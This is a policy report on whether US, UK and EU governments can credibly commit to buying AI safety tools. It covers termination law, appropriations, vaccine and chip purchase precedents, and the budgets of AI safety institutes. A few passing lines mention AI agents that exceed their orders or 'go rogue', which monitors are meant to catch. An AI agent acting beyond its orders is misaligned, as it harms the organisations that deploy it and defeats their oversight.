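Nearly every federal contract under the FAR allows termination for convenience, which means the government can end the contract even if the supplier is not at fault. Part 49 of *FAR Overhaul* sets out what the government then owes on an ordinary fixed-price contract. The supplier receives the contract price for finished items that meet the specification, its costs for unfinished work, and a reasonable profit on the work it did. It gets no profit on work it never did and no compensation for knock-on losses. The total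 can't exceed the contract price.

Suppose the tool maker has a fixed-price contract to develop and deliver the $40 million tool, and that a 10% profit counts as reasonable.

| What happens | What the agency owes |
|---|---|
| The agency terminates after $4 million of work | About $4.4 million |
| The agency terminates just before the tool is finished, after $10 million of work | About $11 million |
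| The agency terminates after the tool is finished and meets the specification | $40 million |
| The tool fails, and the contract treats failure as default | Nothing, and the tool maker may owe the extra cost of a replacement |
| The purchase was only an option, and the agency lets it lapse | Nothing for the tool |

A tool maker loses little from an early termination, since it gets its money back and can start something else. Termination does the most harm just before completion, because the $11 million payment covers the cost of only one attempt and the tool maker needs each success to cover two. If every successful project were terminated at that point, the tool maker would receive an average of $5.5 million (worth $3.6 million today) for each $10 million it spent.

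Even so, the settlement is much better than nothing. If the tool maker can keep both the settlement and the $5 million the tool would earn elsewhere, the fallback payment is $16 million, and the break-even payment probability drops from 73% to 60%. But Part 49 lets the government deduct the value of materials the supplier keeps or sells. If the agency managed to deduct the $5 million on that ground, the break-even probability would be 67%.

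The agency can also use its right to terminate to renegotiate the price. Shortly before the tool is finished, the agency could offer $17 million instead of $40 million and threaten to terminate the contract if the tool maker refuses, which would leave the maker with $16 million at best. Courts don't allow an agency to terminate in bad faith, and a federal appeals court gave the example of terminating simply to get a better bargain elsewhere in Krygoski Construction v. United States (1996). But judges presume that officials act in good faith, and an official can usually point to some change in priorities.

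Contracts for commercial products and services follow a separate termination rule that could be far more generous. The supplier gets a share of the price equal to the share of the work it has done, plus reasonable costs from the termination. A tool maker that had done 90% of the work could claim $36 million, compared with about $9.9 million under the cost-based rule. A product that isn't on sale yet can count as commercial if it evolved from one that is and if it will be ready by the delivery date. An audit that extends an existing commercial service might qualify, but a wholly new method probably wouldn't. The two sides could also have a long dispute over how much of a research project was complete.

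A tool maker should make sure the contract doesn't treat an honest failure as a default. Otherwise the agency may refuse to pay, then buy a replacement and charge the tool maker the difference.

If the whole development job would cost $50 million against a contract price of $40 million, the agency pays only 80 cents for each dollar of cost, with no profit. It pays no interest on the settlement unless the supplier wins an appeal. A tool maker that works as a subcontractor to a larger firm has no direct claim on the government.

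Suppliers currently have a year to claim a termination payment. A June 2026 proposal would cut that to 90 days without reducing the paperwork. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) warns that suppliers may have to file before their accounts are complete. A tool maker that plans to rely on a termination payment should therefore keep separate accounts for the project from the first day.

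### When a change of law gives a claim

Congress can also undo a promise by changing the law. The leading case on whether the supplier then gets damages is United States v. Winstar (1996), which arose from the savings bank crisis of the 1980s. Regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising that the buyers could count an intangible asset, known as supervisory goodwill, towards the capital they had to hold. In 1989 Congress passed a law that ended this treatment, which left several banks with too little capital. Regulators seized some of them.

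The Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Congress could change the banking rules, but the government had accepted the financial risk of a change when it made the contracts. The government normally owes nothing when a general law, passed for public reasons, happens to make a contract impossible to perform. It is more likely to owe damages if the contract assigned it the risk of that change, or if the law mainly serves to release the government from its own obligations.

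If a law banned a whole type of AI model and left the audit with nothing to examine, the tool maker would probably have no claim unless the contract covered that event. A law that cancelled the government's contracts for AI audits would be much closer to Winstar. But the agreements with the savings banks in Winstar weren't ordinary purchase contracts and didn't let the government terminate for convenience. An agency that buys safety tools usually has that right, so it can end the contract without a new law and pay the smaller sum.

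A promise in a statute can be stronger than one in a contract. The Affordable Care Act provided that the government "shall pay" health insurers part of their losses during the first three years of the new insurance markets. Congress later stopped the responsible agency from using its main funds for this. In Maine Community Health Options v. United States (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the government still owed the money, about $12 billion. Insurers could collect from a permanent fund that pays court judgments, so they didn't need a new appropriation.

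Supporters of a purchase commitment for safety tools could ask Congress for a similar law, with a fixed payment for any tool that passes a stated test. The law would have to require payment, because a law that only permits an agency to buy tools gives nobody a legal claim to payment. The insurers won after about four years of litigation, which a start-up would find harder to survive than a large insurer.

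### Ten years of money for biodefence

Congress came closest to budgeting many years ahead with Project BioShield, a programme to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attack. The government was the only likely customer for many of these products, as it might be for some safety tools. Congress set aside about $5.6 billion for the ten fiscal years from 2004 to 2013, and the Project BioShield Act of July 2004 set the rules for spending it.

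In November 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) signed an $877.5 million contract with VaxGen, a small company, for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. HHS would pay only on delivery, so VaxGen had to finance most of the remaining work itself. VaxGen had never brought a vaccine to market, and it ran into manufacturing problems. In November 2006 the Food and Drug Administration put a clinical trial on hold because it had doubts about the vaccine's stability. VaxGen missed the contract's deadline for starting the trial, and HHS terminated the contract in December. The two sides settled the following year for a small fraction of the original price.

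HHS had the money and still wanted a new anthrax vaccine, but it had bought an early-stage product on terms better suited to one that was nearly finished. In the same month, Congress allowed BioShield contracts to include milestone payments before delivery and created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to support products through the later stages of development. A tool maker with little capital can learn more from VaxGen's payment schedule than from the size of its contract.

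BioShield did pay other suppliers. In 2007 HHS signed a contract worth about $500 million with the Danish company Bavarian Nordic for a smallpox vaccine, and the company delivered it. The fund let HHS sign large contracts without waiting for each year's budget, though it didn't guarantee that any particular firm would succeed.

The ten-year appropriation did not make the fund fully secure. Before the period ended, Congress had moved well over $1 billion of it to other programmes, including earlier-stage research, because HHS hadn't yet obligated the money to a supplier. When the ten years ended, Congress authorised another $2.8 billion for the next five, an average of $560 million a year. An authorisation only permits later appropriations, and Congress appropriated just $255 million for the first year. A company deciding in 2014 whether to start a long project could no longer see money already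 appropriated to buy the finished product.

### Vaccines in 2020 and 2025

Operation Warp Speed, the government's effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, shows how credible a federal purchase commitment can be under very favourable conditions. Emergency laws had already given HHS billions of dollars that it could use over several years. In July 2020, the government signed a $2 billion other transaction agreement with Pfizer. It would pay only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. The FDA authorised the vaccine in December, less than five months later, and the government took the doses. Federal purchases of COVID-19 vaccines eventually reached about $29.2 billion.

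Pfizer had little reason to doubt the United States government's promise to buy its COVID-19 vaccine. The same administration would be in office when the first doses arrived, the public badly wanted the vaccine, and other governments would have bought any doses that the United States refused. A tool maker with a three-year project and few other customers can't infer much from Pfizer's case about whether the government would keep its promise.

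A cancellation in 2025 is closer to its situation. In May, HHS cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million for a pandemic influenza vaccine. HHS had agreed to $590 million of this only in January, in the last days of the previous administration. The vaccine used mRNA, the technology behind Pfizer's and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccines, and the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., distrusted mRNA. Moderna reported encouraging early trial results the same day it announced the cancellation, so technical failure seems an unlikely explanation.

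In August HHS announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. It ended some contracts, removed mRNA work from others and rejected pending proposals. It let a few projects that were near completion continue, including one by Arcturus.

These sums overstate the suppliers' losses, because they are the most the government might have spent and include money it had already paid. A supplier with a cost-based research award can normally recover its allowable costs up to the termination date, plus part of its fee if it has one. Neither HHS nor Moderna appears to have published the settlement. Moderna also kept its vaccine and found some fallback funding. In December 2025 CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemics, agreed to support a late-stage trial with up to $54 million, about 7% of what HHS had cancelled.

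Moderna's first award, like Pfizer's purchase, came under an other transaction agreement, so the more flexible legal form didn't protect it. The main difference was that the officials in charge in 2020 wanted the product and those in 2025 didn't. A contract signed at the end of 2026 for a tool due at the end of 2029 would have to survive a presidential election. AI safety is also politically contested, and a new administration might view its predecessor's purchase of safety audits much as Kennedy viewed mRNA vaccines.

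### The fiscal 2027 stopgap

Even without a change of president, an agency may not know its budget for the current year. On 2 September 2026, President Trump signed a temporary law that funded the government until 11 December. None of the 12 annual spending bills for fiscal 2027 had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The House had passed three and the Senate none. When the fiscal year began, an agency that depended on those bills knew its budget for only the next 72 days, while a three-year promise lasts almost 1,100.

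Another temporary funding law seemed the most likely outcome. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the White House had suggested an extension to 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. Congress had still not agreed on an extension by 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). Without one, parts of the government would lose their funding for the third time in 2026.

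Even when temporary funding laws pass on time, they generally hold agencies to the previous year's spending and forbid them to start new programmes. An agency that wanted to begin buying safety tools in fiscal 2027 might be unable to sign its first contract until spring, with only half the fiscal year left to obligate annual money.

A full lapse doesn't void a contract the agency has already funded, and the tool maker can often go on working. But the officials who would run an acceptance test or approve an invoice may have been sent home. Education Week notes that the shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days. A tool maker waiting for $40 million, with lenders to repay, should allow for a similar delay.

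*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. It also reports a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members. The caucus makes funding for safety tools a little more plausible, but an agency can't commit to purchases on the basis of political support alone.

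### Agencies that would use the tools themselves

If an agency needs a safety tool for its own AI systems, refusing to pay would leave it without the tool. Its promise to buy is therefore more believable than one from an agency that supports AI safety in general, such as a technology programme that would fund the tool for others to use.

The Defense Department has the strongest need. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and its policy requires it to test autonomous weapons before using them. If an AI agent on a military network exceeds its orders, the department suffers the damage, so a monitor that reliably catches such behaviour would be worth having under almost any leadership. The department's appropriations also last longer than those of most agencies, and it has much experience with other transaction agreements.

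But it could build a rival monitor in its own laboratories or ask a large contractor to build one. It might also want a classified version that the tool maker can't sell to anyone else, which would reduce the fallback payment. A tool maker should try to keep the right to sell a civilian version and be wary of joining as a subcontractor.

The Department of Homeland Security needs AI safety tools but is a less dependable buyer. It uses AI in its own work, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps protect government networks and essential services. Tools that detect attacks by AI agents would help with both. However, The Rio Times reports that parts of the department went without funding from 14 February to 30 April 2026, the longest lapse on record for a federal department. The cybersecurity agency's nominated director was also still waiting for a Senate vote in December.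 A contract with the department is most valuable if it obligates the whole price at signing, because this makes the tool maker less vulnerable to another funding lapse.

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of other agencies and has arranged cheap access to AI models for them. It would want some safety tools to check what it offers, but most of the demand would come from those agencies. Its usual contracts give a supplier the right to sell at agreed prices, with only a small guaranteed minimum. Such a contract is valuable to a company with a finished product but gives companies almost no incentive to develop a new one.

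GSA could still improve the fallback payment. National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) describes a proposal that would require agencies to use certain government-wide contracts whenever one suits their needs. A safety tool on such a contract could reach many agencies without a separate competition for each. The same set of proposals would let agencies use simplified procedures for commercial purchases of up to $9 million. Ten audits at $1 million each would exceed that limit by $1 million.

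Of the three, only the Defense Department seems a plausible buyer for the $40 million tool on a three-year promise, and only if it obligates the price at signing. If payment depended on later appropriations, the tool maker would need to believe the promise had about a 90% chance of surviving each year, which is hard to justify after 2025 and 2026. A tool that took a year to build would be a much better bet. With the same costs, price and odds of success, its maker would break even if the promise had about a 51% chance of being kept, and the promise might have to survive only one new budget.

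## Buying through British and European procurement agencies

A British department can usually count on Parliament to approve its budget, because the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and would fall if it couldn't get its spending approved. Ministers also plan spending several years ahead, but they can change those plans at any time, and they often announce a purchase long before anybody signs a contract.

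### How far ahead Britain plans its spending

The Treasury sets departments' budgets in spending reviews. The June 2025 review covered day-to-day spending up to March 2029 and capital spending up to March 2030. A department might promise at the end of 2026 to pay $40 million three years later for the safety tool in the earlier example. It would have a planned budget for that date only if the purchase counted as capital. Research and development count as capital, and so can software that the department will own and use for years. A yearly audit service would usually be day-to-day spending.

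Parliament still votes the money one financial year at a time, from 1 April to 31 March. A department loses whatever it hasn't used by the end of the year, unless the Treasury lets it carry some over. Unlike a US agency, it therefore can't obligate the whole price at signing and pay years later, so its supplier depends on future votes. The Commons last refused such a request in 1919, when it denied the Lord Chancellor the money for a bathroom, so this risk seems small.

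Ministers are a bigger threat to a long-term commitment than Parliament. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of a new national supercomputer, and the university spent £31 million on a building to house it. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the £800 million project, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a set of public computers for AI research. It said the Conservatives had never funded either. Labour revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025, but a year later the government had still not issued the tender, according to *A decisive shift to power British AI*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

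The Treasury plans another spending review in 2027, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029. A promise made now to buy tools at the end of 2029 would have to survive both.

### What a contract with the Crown is worth

Government departments make contracts on behalf of the Crown, the legal name for the British state. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, a supplier can sue the Crown for an unpaid debt or for damages. A court can't order the Crown to complete a purchase, and bailiffs can't seize its property, but departments pay what courts award.

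Under English law, damages for breach of contract normally put the supplier where it would have been if the buyer had honoured the contract, so they include lost profit. A British department can terminate for convenience and pay less only if the contract allows it. Many standard government contracts do, often on a few months' notice. A tool maker should try to have that clause removed or insist on a large cancellation charge.

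Suppose the tool maker succeeds, but the department refuses to pay the $40 million. The tool maker sells the tool elsewhere for $5 million and wins the other $35 million after two years in court. At its required return of 15%, the two sums are worth about $31.5 million on the day the department should have paid. A working tool has to bring in $30.4 million to justify the investment. The tool maker could therefore invest even if it expected to sue, provided it was sure of winning and its legal costs were small.

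A British agency's promise to buy can be worthless if the contract makes payment depend on Parliament providing the money. In Churchward v The Queen (1865), a contractor had agreed to carry mail across the Channel for a yearly sum on those terms. Parliament then expressly refused to pay him, and he lost his case. A company making AI safety tools should refuse similar wording.

An unconditional contract still binds the state after a change of government. The best illustration is an Australian case, New South Wales v Bardolph (1934). A state government had booked a year's advertising in a newspaper called Labor Weekly. A new government took office and refused to pay, but the owner kept printing the advertisements and sued. The High Court of Australia held that the contract bound the state, even though its parliament still had to provide the money. The decision doesn't bind English courts, but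 English lawyers generally treat it as a good guide.

The Crown can't make some promises binding. During the First World War, Swedish shipowners sent a ship to Britain after British officials assured them in writing that it would be free to leave. The government then refused to release it. In the Amphitrite case (1921), a judge rejected the owners' claim because a government can't sign away its freedom to act on matters of national welfare. He added that a government must honour an ordinary commercial contract or pay damages.

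Buying an audit is clearly commercial, unlike promising that a law requiring every frontier developer to buy audits will stay in force until 2030. Such a law might create far more demand than ministers' own purchases, but a tool maker could not hold ministers to the promise.

### The £150 million promise to buy AI chips

The closest British precedent for a commitment to buy safety tools is a promise to buy AI chips. In November 2025 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the government would be the "first customer" for new British AI hardware. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th November 2025* (2025) offered up to £100 million to buy the hardware for public supercomputers once it met a high performance benchmark. The promise covered inference chips, which run trained AI models. Smyth and Heikkilä (2025), in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*,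 report that Kendall's department modelled the promise on the purchase of COVID-19 vaccines.

The offer was "subject to due diligence". In WiredGov's *New package puts AI at the heart of "national renewal"*, the trade association techUK attributed this condition to the offer's novelty. British departments need the Treasury's consent for novel spending, however small the sum. A chip maker that started work because of the November announcement was therefore relying on a purchase that the government had not yet cleared.

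In June 2026 the sum rose to £150 million. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) included it in a £750 million budget for a new supercomputer, promised to award it that summer, and added £250 million for a later round of specialised hardware. DSIT calls the £150 million an advance market commitment, but in this report's terms it is an advance purchase commitment, because the government pays the whole price and decides whether to buy.

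The plan omits the terms a supplier would need to rely on it: performance figures for the chips, someone to judge whether the chips meet them, a payment date and a cancellation charge. Bidders may have received these terms privately, but the public documents create no debt that a court could enforce. DSIT can withdraw at any time before it signs a contract.

DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might house the machine, gives some clues about the terms. In late July DSIT still described the purchase as "upcoming". It expected the first chips to be running by early 2028, at a site it had not yet chosen, and wanted the host to help install and test them. If the contract pays the chip maker only once its chips work in the finished system, a late power connection could delay that payment. DSIT also said it would adapt the system's requirements as technology advanced,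 so a supplier would want the contract to fix the requirements for its own chips.

An award in summer 2026 would have left about 18 months before the first chips had to work, which suits a company with an advanced design much better than one with only an idea. The likely bidders also have other sources of money. Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* describes a November 2026 funding round in which Fractile, a chip designer, raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion. Even if Fractile won the whole £150 million, it would be hard to argue that the purchase had created the company. A maker of safety tools would probably depend much more on a government promise to buy.

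The government has bought shares in Fractile and in a rival, OLIX, through Sovereign AI, its programme for backing British AI companies. It therefore has a reason to want their chips to succeed, which makes it less likely to refuse payment for a working product. But a third company might doubt that a buyer with shares in two of its competitors would judge its chips fairly. The same problem would arise if a government invested in one maker of safety tools and then ran the acceptance test for every maker's tools.

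Chip companies welcomed the promise. Lumai's *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) called it "a significant signal of intent". An executive at Oriole Networks, which makes optical links between chips, told Raconteur that government was becoming a customer as well as an investor. Raconteur noted that DSIT hadn't guaranteed to spend any of the money on British chips. Companies that hope to win contracts can praise the promise without acting on it, and neither company said it had increased its investment as a result.

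### Whether the promise survived new ministers

Some of the people behind the promise were soon replaced. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* reports that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, personally announced about £400 million of chip purchases in June, including the £150 million. By the end of August, John Healey was the new chancellor. By November, a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was publishing news about AI chips, so DSIT's responsibilities had apparently moved too. Kanishka Narayan was still the minister for AI.

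We found no contract award or cancellation by early December 2026, though officials may have signed a contract without announcing it. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary of the AI measures in the autumn Budget, doesn't mention the chips. That is only weak evidence that the government changed its mind, because the summary focuses on new funding and the chips already had a budget. The new ministers also kept investing in chip companies, which suggests they shared the aim.

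The most likely explanation is that the purchase is late, but a delay can still be expensive for a supplier. A company that began spending in November 2025 had by then paid its engineers for a year and, as far as the public record shows, still had no contract to show a lender. If a tool maker in that position had already raised its money based on the announcement, another year's delay could put it out of business.

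### Paying for development instead

A second British programme, the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, pays companies while they work. The government opened its first competitions on 31 August 2026 with £100 million, according to the UK Government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The autumn Budget added £80 million.

The scheme announced its first two contracts on 2 December (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). Arondite, a defence company, gets £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword gets £2 million over 18 months to run openly available models on British computers and halve the cost of the models' output. Both companies keep the intellectual property they create. The announcement contains no promise to buy the finished products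 in quantity.

With these contracts, as with a grant, a supplier has to take much less on trust than with the chip commitment, because the work starts now and the budget already exists.

A development contract could also make a later promise easier to accept. While planning the scheme, Sovereign AI considered contracts of up to £5 million (about $6.5 million). If such a contract paid $6.5 million of the safety tool's $10 million development cost as the work proceeded, the tool maker would have to find only $3.5 million itself. With an even chance of success and a three-year wait, a working tool would then have to bring in about $10.6 million, of which other customers would supply $5 million. A separate promise to pay $40 million would justify the investment if the tool maker thought it had at least a 16% chance of being kept, compared with 73% without the development contract.

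No British agency has offered this combination for a safety tool. But techUK notes that the scheme now covers AI assurance, the checking of AI systems, so a maker of audits or monitors could apply. The next round opens on 7 December, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. techUK is interested in whether successful pilots will lead to actual contracts. A tool maker should ask for a purchase price and a test in the development contract, while the government can still choose another supplier and the tool maker can still decline.

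### Yearly fees for antibiotics

The National Health Service (NHS) has a longer record of paying for new antibiotics it may hardly use. Doctors keep these drugs in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them. This is good for patients but means the drugs sell little, and many large companies have given up antibiotic research.

In July 2022 NHS England began paying two companies a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year each, however much of their drugs it used. Shionogi received the fee for cefiderocol and Pfizer for ceftazidime–avibactam. The contracts initially ran for three years, and the NHS could extend them to ten. The companies had to keep the drugs available and promote their careful use. In 2024 the NHS set out a permanent scheme, with fees of roughly £5 million to £20 million a year, depending on how well a drug scores against published criteria.

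The NHS could leave by not extending a contract. Ten years at £10 million a year totals £100 million, but a supplier that needs a 15% return would value it at about £50 million today, of which about £23 million comes from the first three years. A tool maker that received a similar offer for a yearly audit service should base its decision on the first three years and treat any later payments as a bonus.

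Both drugs were already on sale, so the contracts couldn't have prompted their invention. The NHS hoped that paying well for finished drugs would persuade companies to start on new ones. Companies welcomed the scheme but argued that other countries had to follow, because Britain is only a few per cent of the world market for medicines. In 2023 Shionogi bought Qpex Biopharma, an American antibiotic developer. That fits the NHS's hopes, but Shionogi sells in many countries and might well have bought Qpex anyway.

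Yearly fees would suit safety tools that a buyer needs to have ready but seldom uses. An agency might pay a team to stay prepared to examine a model after a serious incident. The fee would support the team in years without investigations, when payment per investigation would leave it with no income. However, a new official is also most likely to question the fee in those years.

### The EU's seven-year budget

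The European Union sets spending limits for seven years at a time. The current limits run from 2021 to the end of 2027. The European Parliament and the member states' governments agree a budget within these limits every year.

That yearly budget limits both commitments, which are the promises the EU may make during the year, and payments, which are the cash it may hand over. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore sign a contract in 2027, charge the full price to that year's commitments and pay in 2029. This protects a supplier better than a British department's spending plan does, because the EU has already counted the promise against its budget.

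How far ahead the EU can plan depends on how much of its seven-year budget period is left. In December 2026 its agreed spending limits have only a year left. In July 2025 the Commission proposed limits for 2028 to 2034, but all 27 governments have to agree on them and the Parliament has to consent. If they can't agree in time, the limits for 2027 continue. A tool maker would do best to negotiate early in a new period, or to have the whole price committed before the old one ends.

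The Commission buys little AI software for itself, so most European purchases of safety tools would come from national agencies with their own yearly budgets. EU law gives those agencies several ways to buy something that doesn't exist yet. The best known is pre-commercial procurement. An agency hires several competing companies to design a solution, picks the best few to build prototypes, and has fewer still test a small batch. The companies usually keep their intellectual property, and the agency can use the results. To buy the finished product in quantity, the agency normally has to hold a new competition, which the company that developed it may lose.

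An innovation partnership comes closer to an advance purchase commitment. One procedure covers development and purchase, so the agency can buy the result without a second competition if it meets the agreed performance at no more than the agreed cost. But the agency can end the partnership after any stage if the tender documents allow it. For a safety tool that takes three years to develop, the conditions for ending the partnership at each stage would matter more than the price.

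European bodies are now trying a version of this for chips. The Chips JU, an EU partnership that funds semiconductor work, describes a scheme in which up to ten projects first get up to €1 million each to demonstrate their chips on a common test platform. Further rounds reduce the number of projects. A group of computing centres and cloud companies, with €70 million of EU money, runs the platform and buys pilot systems from the winners. Testing before purchase protects the buyers from paying for chips that don't work.

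Agencies could buy safety tools the same way. Several could share a set of models with planted faults and agree to buy only from tool makers whose audits found the faults. Tool makers would know the test before they invested, but they would still need a named buyer's promise to buy, since passing the test wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to pay them.

### Vaccine contracts that buyers regretted

COVID-19 repeatedly tested whether Britain and the EU would keep promises they had come to regret. In September 2020 the British government ordered 60 million doses of a vaccine that the French company Valneva was still developing, and helped to finance its factory in Scotland. It later raised the order to 100 million doses. A year after the first order, when Britain had plenty of other vaccines, the government gave notice to end the contract. It accused Valneva of breaching its obligations, which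 Valneva denied. The vaccine won British approval in April 2022, and the two sides settled that June.

Valneva had found a second customer in the meantime. In November 2021 the Commission agreed to let EU countries buy up to 60 million doses over two years. But the vaccine's European approval came late, demand had fallen, and in July 2022 the order shrank to 1.25 million. A tool maker should therefore be careful when estimating its own sales to other buyers. If a new kind of AI model makes an audit useless to the British government, the audit will probably become useless to everyone else at the same time, and the tool maker will lose the fallback payment when it needs it.

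Pfizer had a Covid vaccine that worked and was willing to enforce its contract in court. In May 2021 the European Commission signed for 900 million doses on behalf of the member states, with an option on 900 million more. Each state had to pay for its own share. In April 2022 Poland stopped accepting and paying for doses, claiming that the war in Ukraine and the cost of looking after refugees released it from the contract.

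In May 2023 Pfizer and the Commission agreed to cut the number of doses and spread deliveries over a longer period, in return for a fee. Poland refused to join, and that September Pfizer sued it in Brussels, under Belgian law, for about €1.3 billion covering some 60 million doses. Pfizer also sued Romania for roughly €550 million. We could not confirm a final ruling in either case, so the suits are better evidence about delay than about what a court will finally order.

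Pfizer could withstand a long delay in payment. About 17 months passed between Poland's refusal and the lawsuit, and a hearing, a judgment and any appeal had to follow. In the safety tool example, waiting four years for the disputed $35 million instead of two would cut the combined value of the award and the $5 million sale from $31.5 million to about $25 million. A tool maker that expected to have to sue could then no longer justify the investment. To invest, it would need to see at least a 36% chance that the buyer would pay on time.

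A contract can deal with much of this by charging interest on late payment at about the tool maker's cost of capital, so that the buyer gains little by stalling. If several countries buy together, the contract should also state what each one owes and whether the others must pay if one refuses. Pfizer had an agreement with a bloc of 27 countries but had to pursue Poland and Romania separately.

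## Government AI safety institutes as buyers

Government AI safety institutes test advanced AI models and study the risks they pose. An institute could help a tool maker by paying for its tool, or by certifying that the tool works while someone else pays. The institute can pay only if it has money that it will still control years from now, and it needs expertise, access to AI models and the freedom to publish its findings to certify tools.

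An institute that agreed to buy a tool and also judged whether it met the specification could easily get out of its promise. If money ran short, it could report that the tool had narrowly failed. A tool maker should therefore want an outside judge for any tool the institute has agreed to buy.

An institute's certificate is valuable even if the institute never buys anything. In the base example, a buyer promises $40 million for a tool that would otherwise sell for $5 million, and the tool maker needs at least a 73% chance that the buyer will pay. If the certificate raised that $5 million price to $15 million, a 62% chance would be enough.

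### Who signs for an institute

The institutes in Britain, the United States, Canada and the European Union all belong to larger public bodies, which sign contracts for them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, so the Crown would be the buyer. The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and Canada's institute is part of the federal industry department.

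If ministers close an institute or merge it with another body, the state still owes the tool maker whatever the contract requires. But the people at the institute who understand the tool can't commit the money, so an enthusiastic letter from its director gives the maker little assurance of a sale.

How much an institute can commit also depends on its parent organisation's finances. A US agency can't commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so an institute with $10 million a year could sign a contract for the $40 million tool only if NIST found most of the money elsewhere. NIST has little to spare, since its laboratory programmes received $843.9 million for fiscal 2026 and the president asked for only $729.2 million for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). A British department can sign a contract for more than an institute's yearly budget, but the purchase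 then competes with the department's other plans for money.

### Britain's growing institute

AISI has more money than any other government AI safety institute. Mint reports that it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. At that rate the money would last a little over three and a half years, roughly the period covered by the June 2025 spending review. We found no official breakdown by year. A payment at the end of 2029 would fall after the review's plans for day-to-day spending end.

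AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million. We found no published spending period for this sum either. If the government spread it evenly over three years, AISI's budget would rise to about £106 million a year. The base example's $40 million is about £31 million. That is nearly half of AISI's present annual budget and 29% of the larger one.

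AISI has survived one change of governing party. A Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Labour government that took office in 2024 shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer within weeks but kept the institute, renamed it and later increased its funding. Most new public bodies have less evidence of lasting political support. But Labour liked the institute, so its decision to keep it doesn't show that a government would pay a large bill for something it no longer wanted.

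Some future purchases may go through bodies other than AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, and a £25 million challenge fund for AI and cyber security. One of these might be a more suitable customer than AISI for a company that makes tools for monitoring agents.

### What AISI pays for now

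The AI Security Institute's grant programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and later grew to £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* names 15 partners, including the Canadian and Australian institutes, British research funders, philanthropic funders, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even if all the partners agreed to spend the whole fund on one purchase, it would be about £4 million short of the payment in the base example.

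More than 800 teams applied for the first round. AISI's staff checked every application against criteria including relevance and feasibility, and shortlisted 101. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and chose 60. This experience would be useful if the institute one day had to write a specification for a tool. But the reviewers were judging whether a plan was promising, not whether a finished product qualified for a $40 million payment.

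Most of the projects are too early for a purchase commitment. One team, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is studying a training method whose results would be easier to predict. Another team is applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI systems. Of the three projects that AISI describes in detail, Scientist AI is the closest to a product. It comes from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The system tracks where information came from and how far to trust it, and one part checks hypotheses that another proposes. But nobody could yet write an acceptance test for "safe by design", the quality LawZero is aiming for. Grants are the right way to pay for such work, so AISI's preference for them doesn't show that it would refuse to buy a better-defined tool.

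AISI has also come closer to paying for results. In November 2024 it offered bounties for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for software that helps AI models act as agents. A small team could finish the work quickly, so applicants didn't have to trust AISI for three years.

### Ten million dollars and several larger proposals

The Biden administration created the US institute as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

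Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, which includes money from a federal technology fund that has lent it $10 million over two years. The loan gives a tool maker little assurance that CAISI will have money to buy tools in 2029, when it may be repaying the fund.

The president's fiscal 2027 request to Congress would raise the institute's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal, who work on NIST's budget and planning. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives a total of $27 million, apparently because the committee leaves about $0.9 million of general adjustments to NIST's AI budget out of the institute's share. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended only up to $15 million, part of which would have to fund grants for securing AI chips and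 verifying their location.

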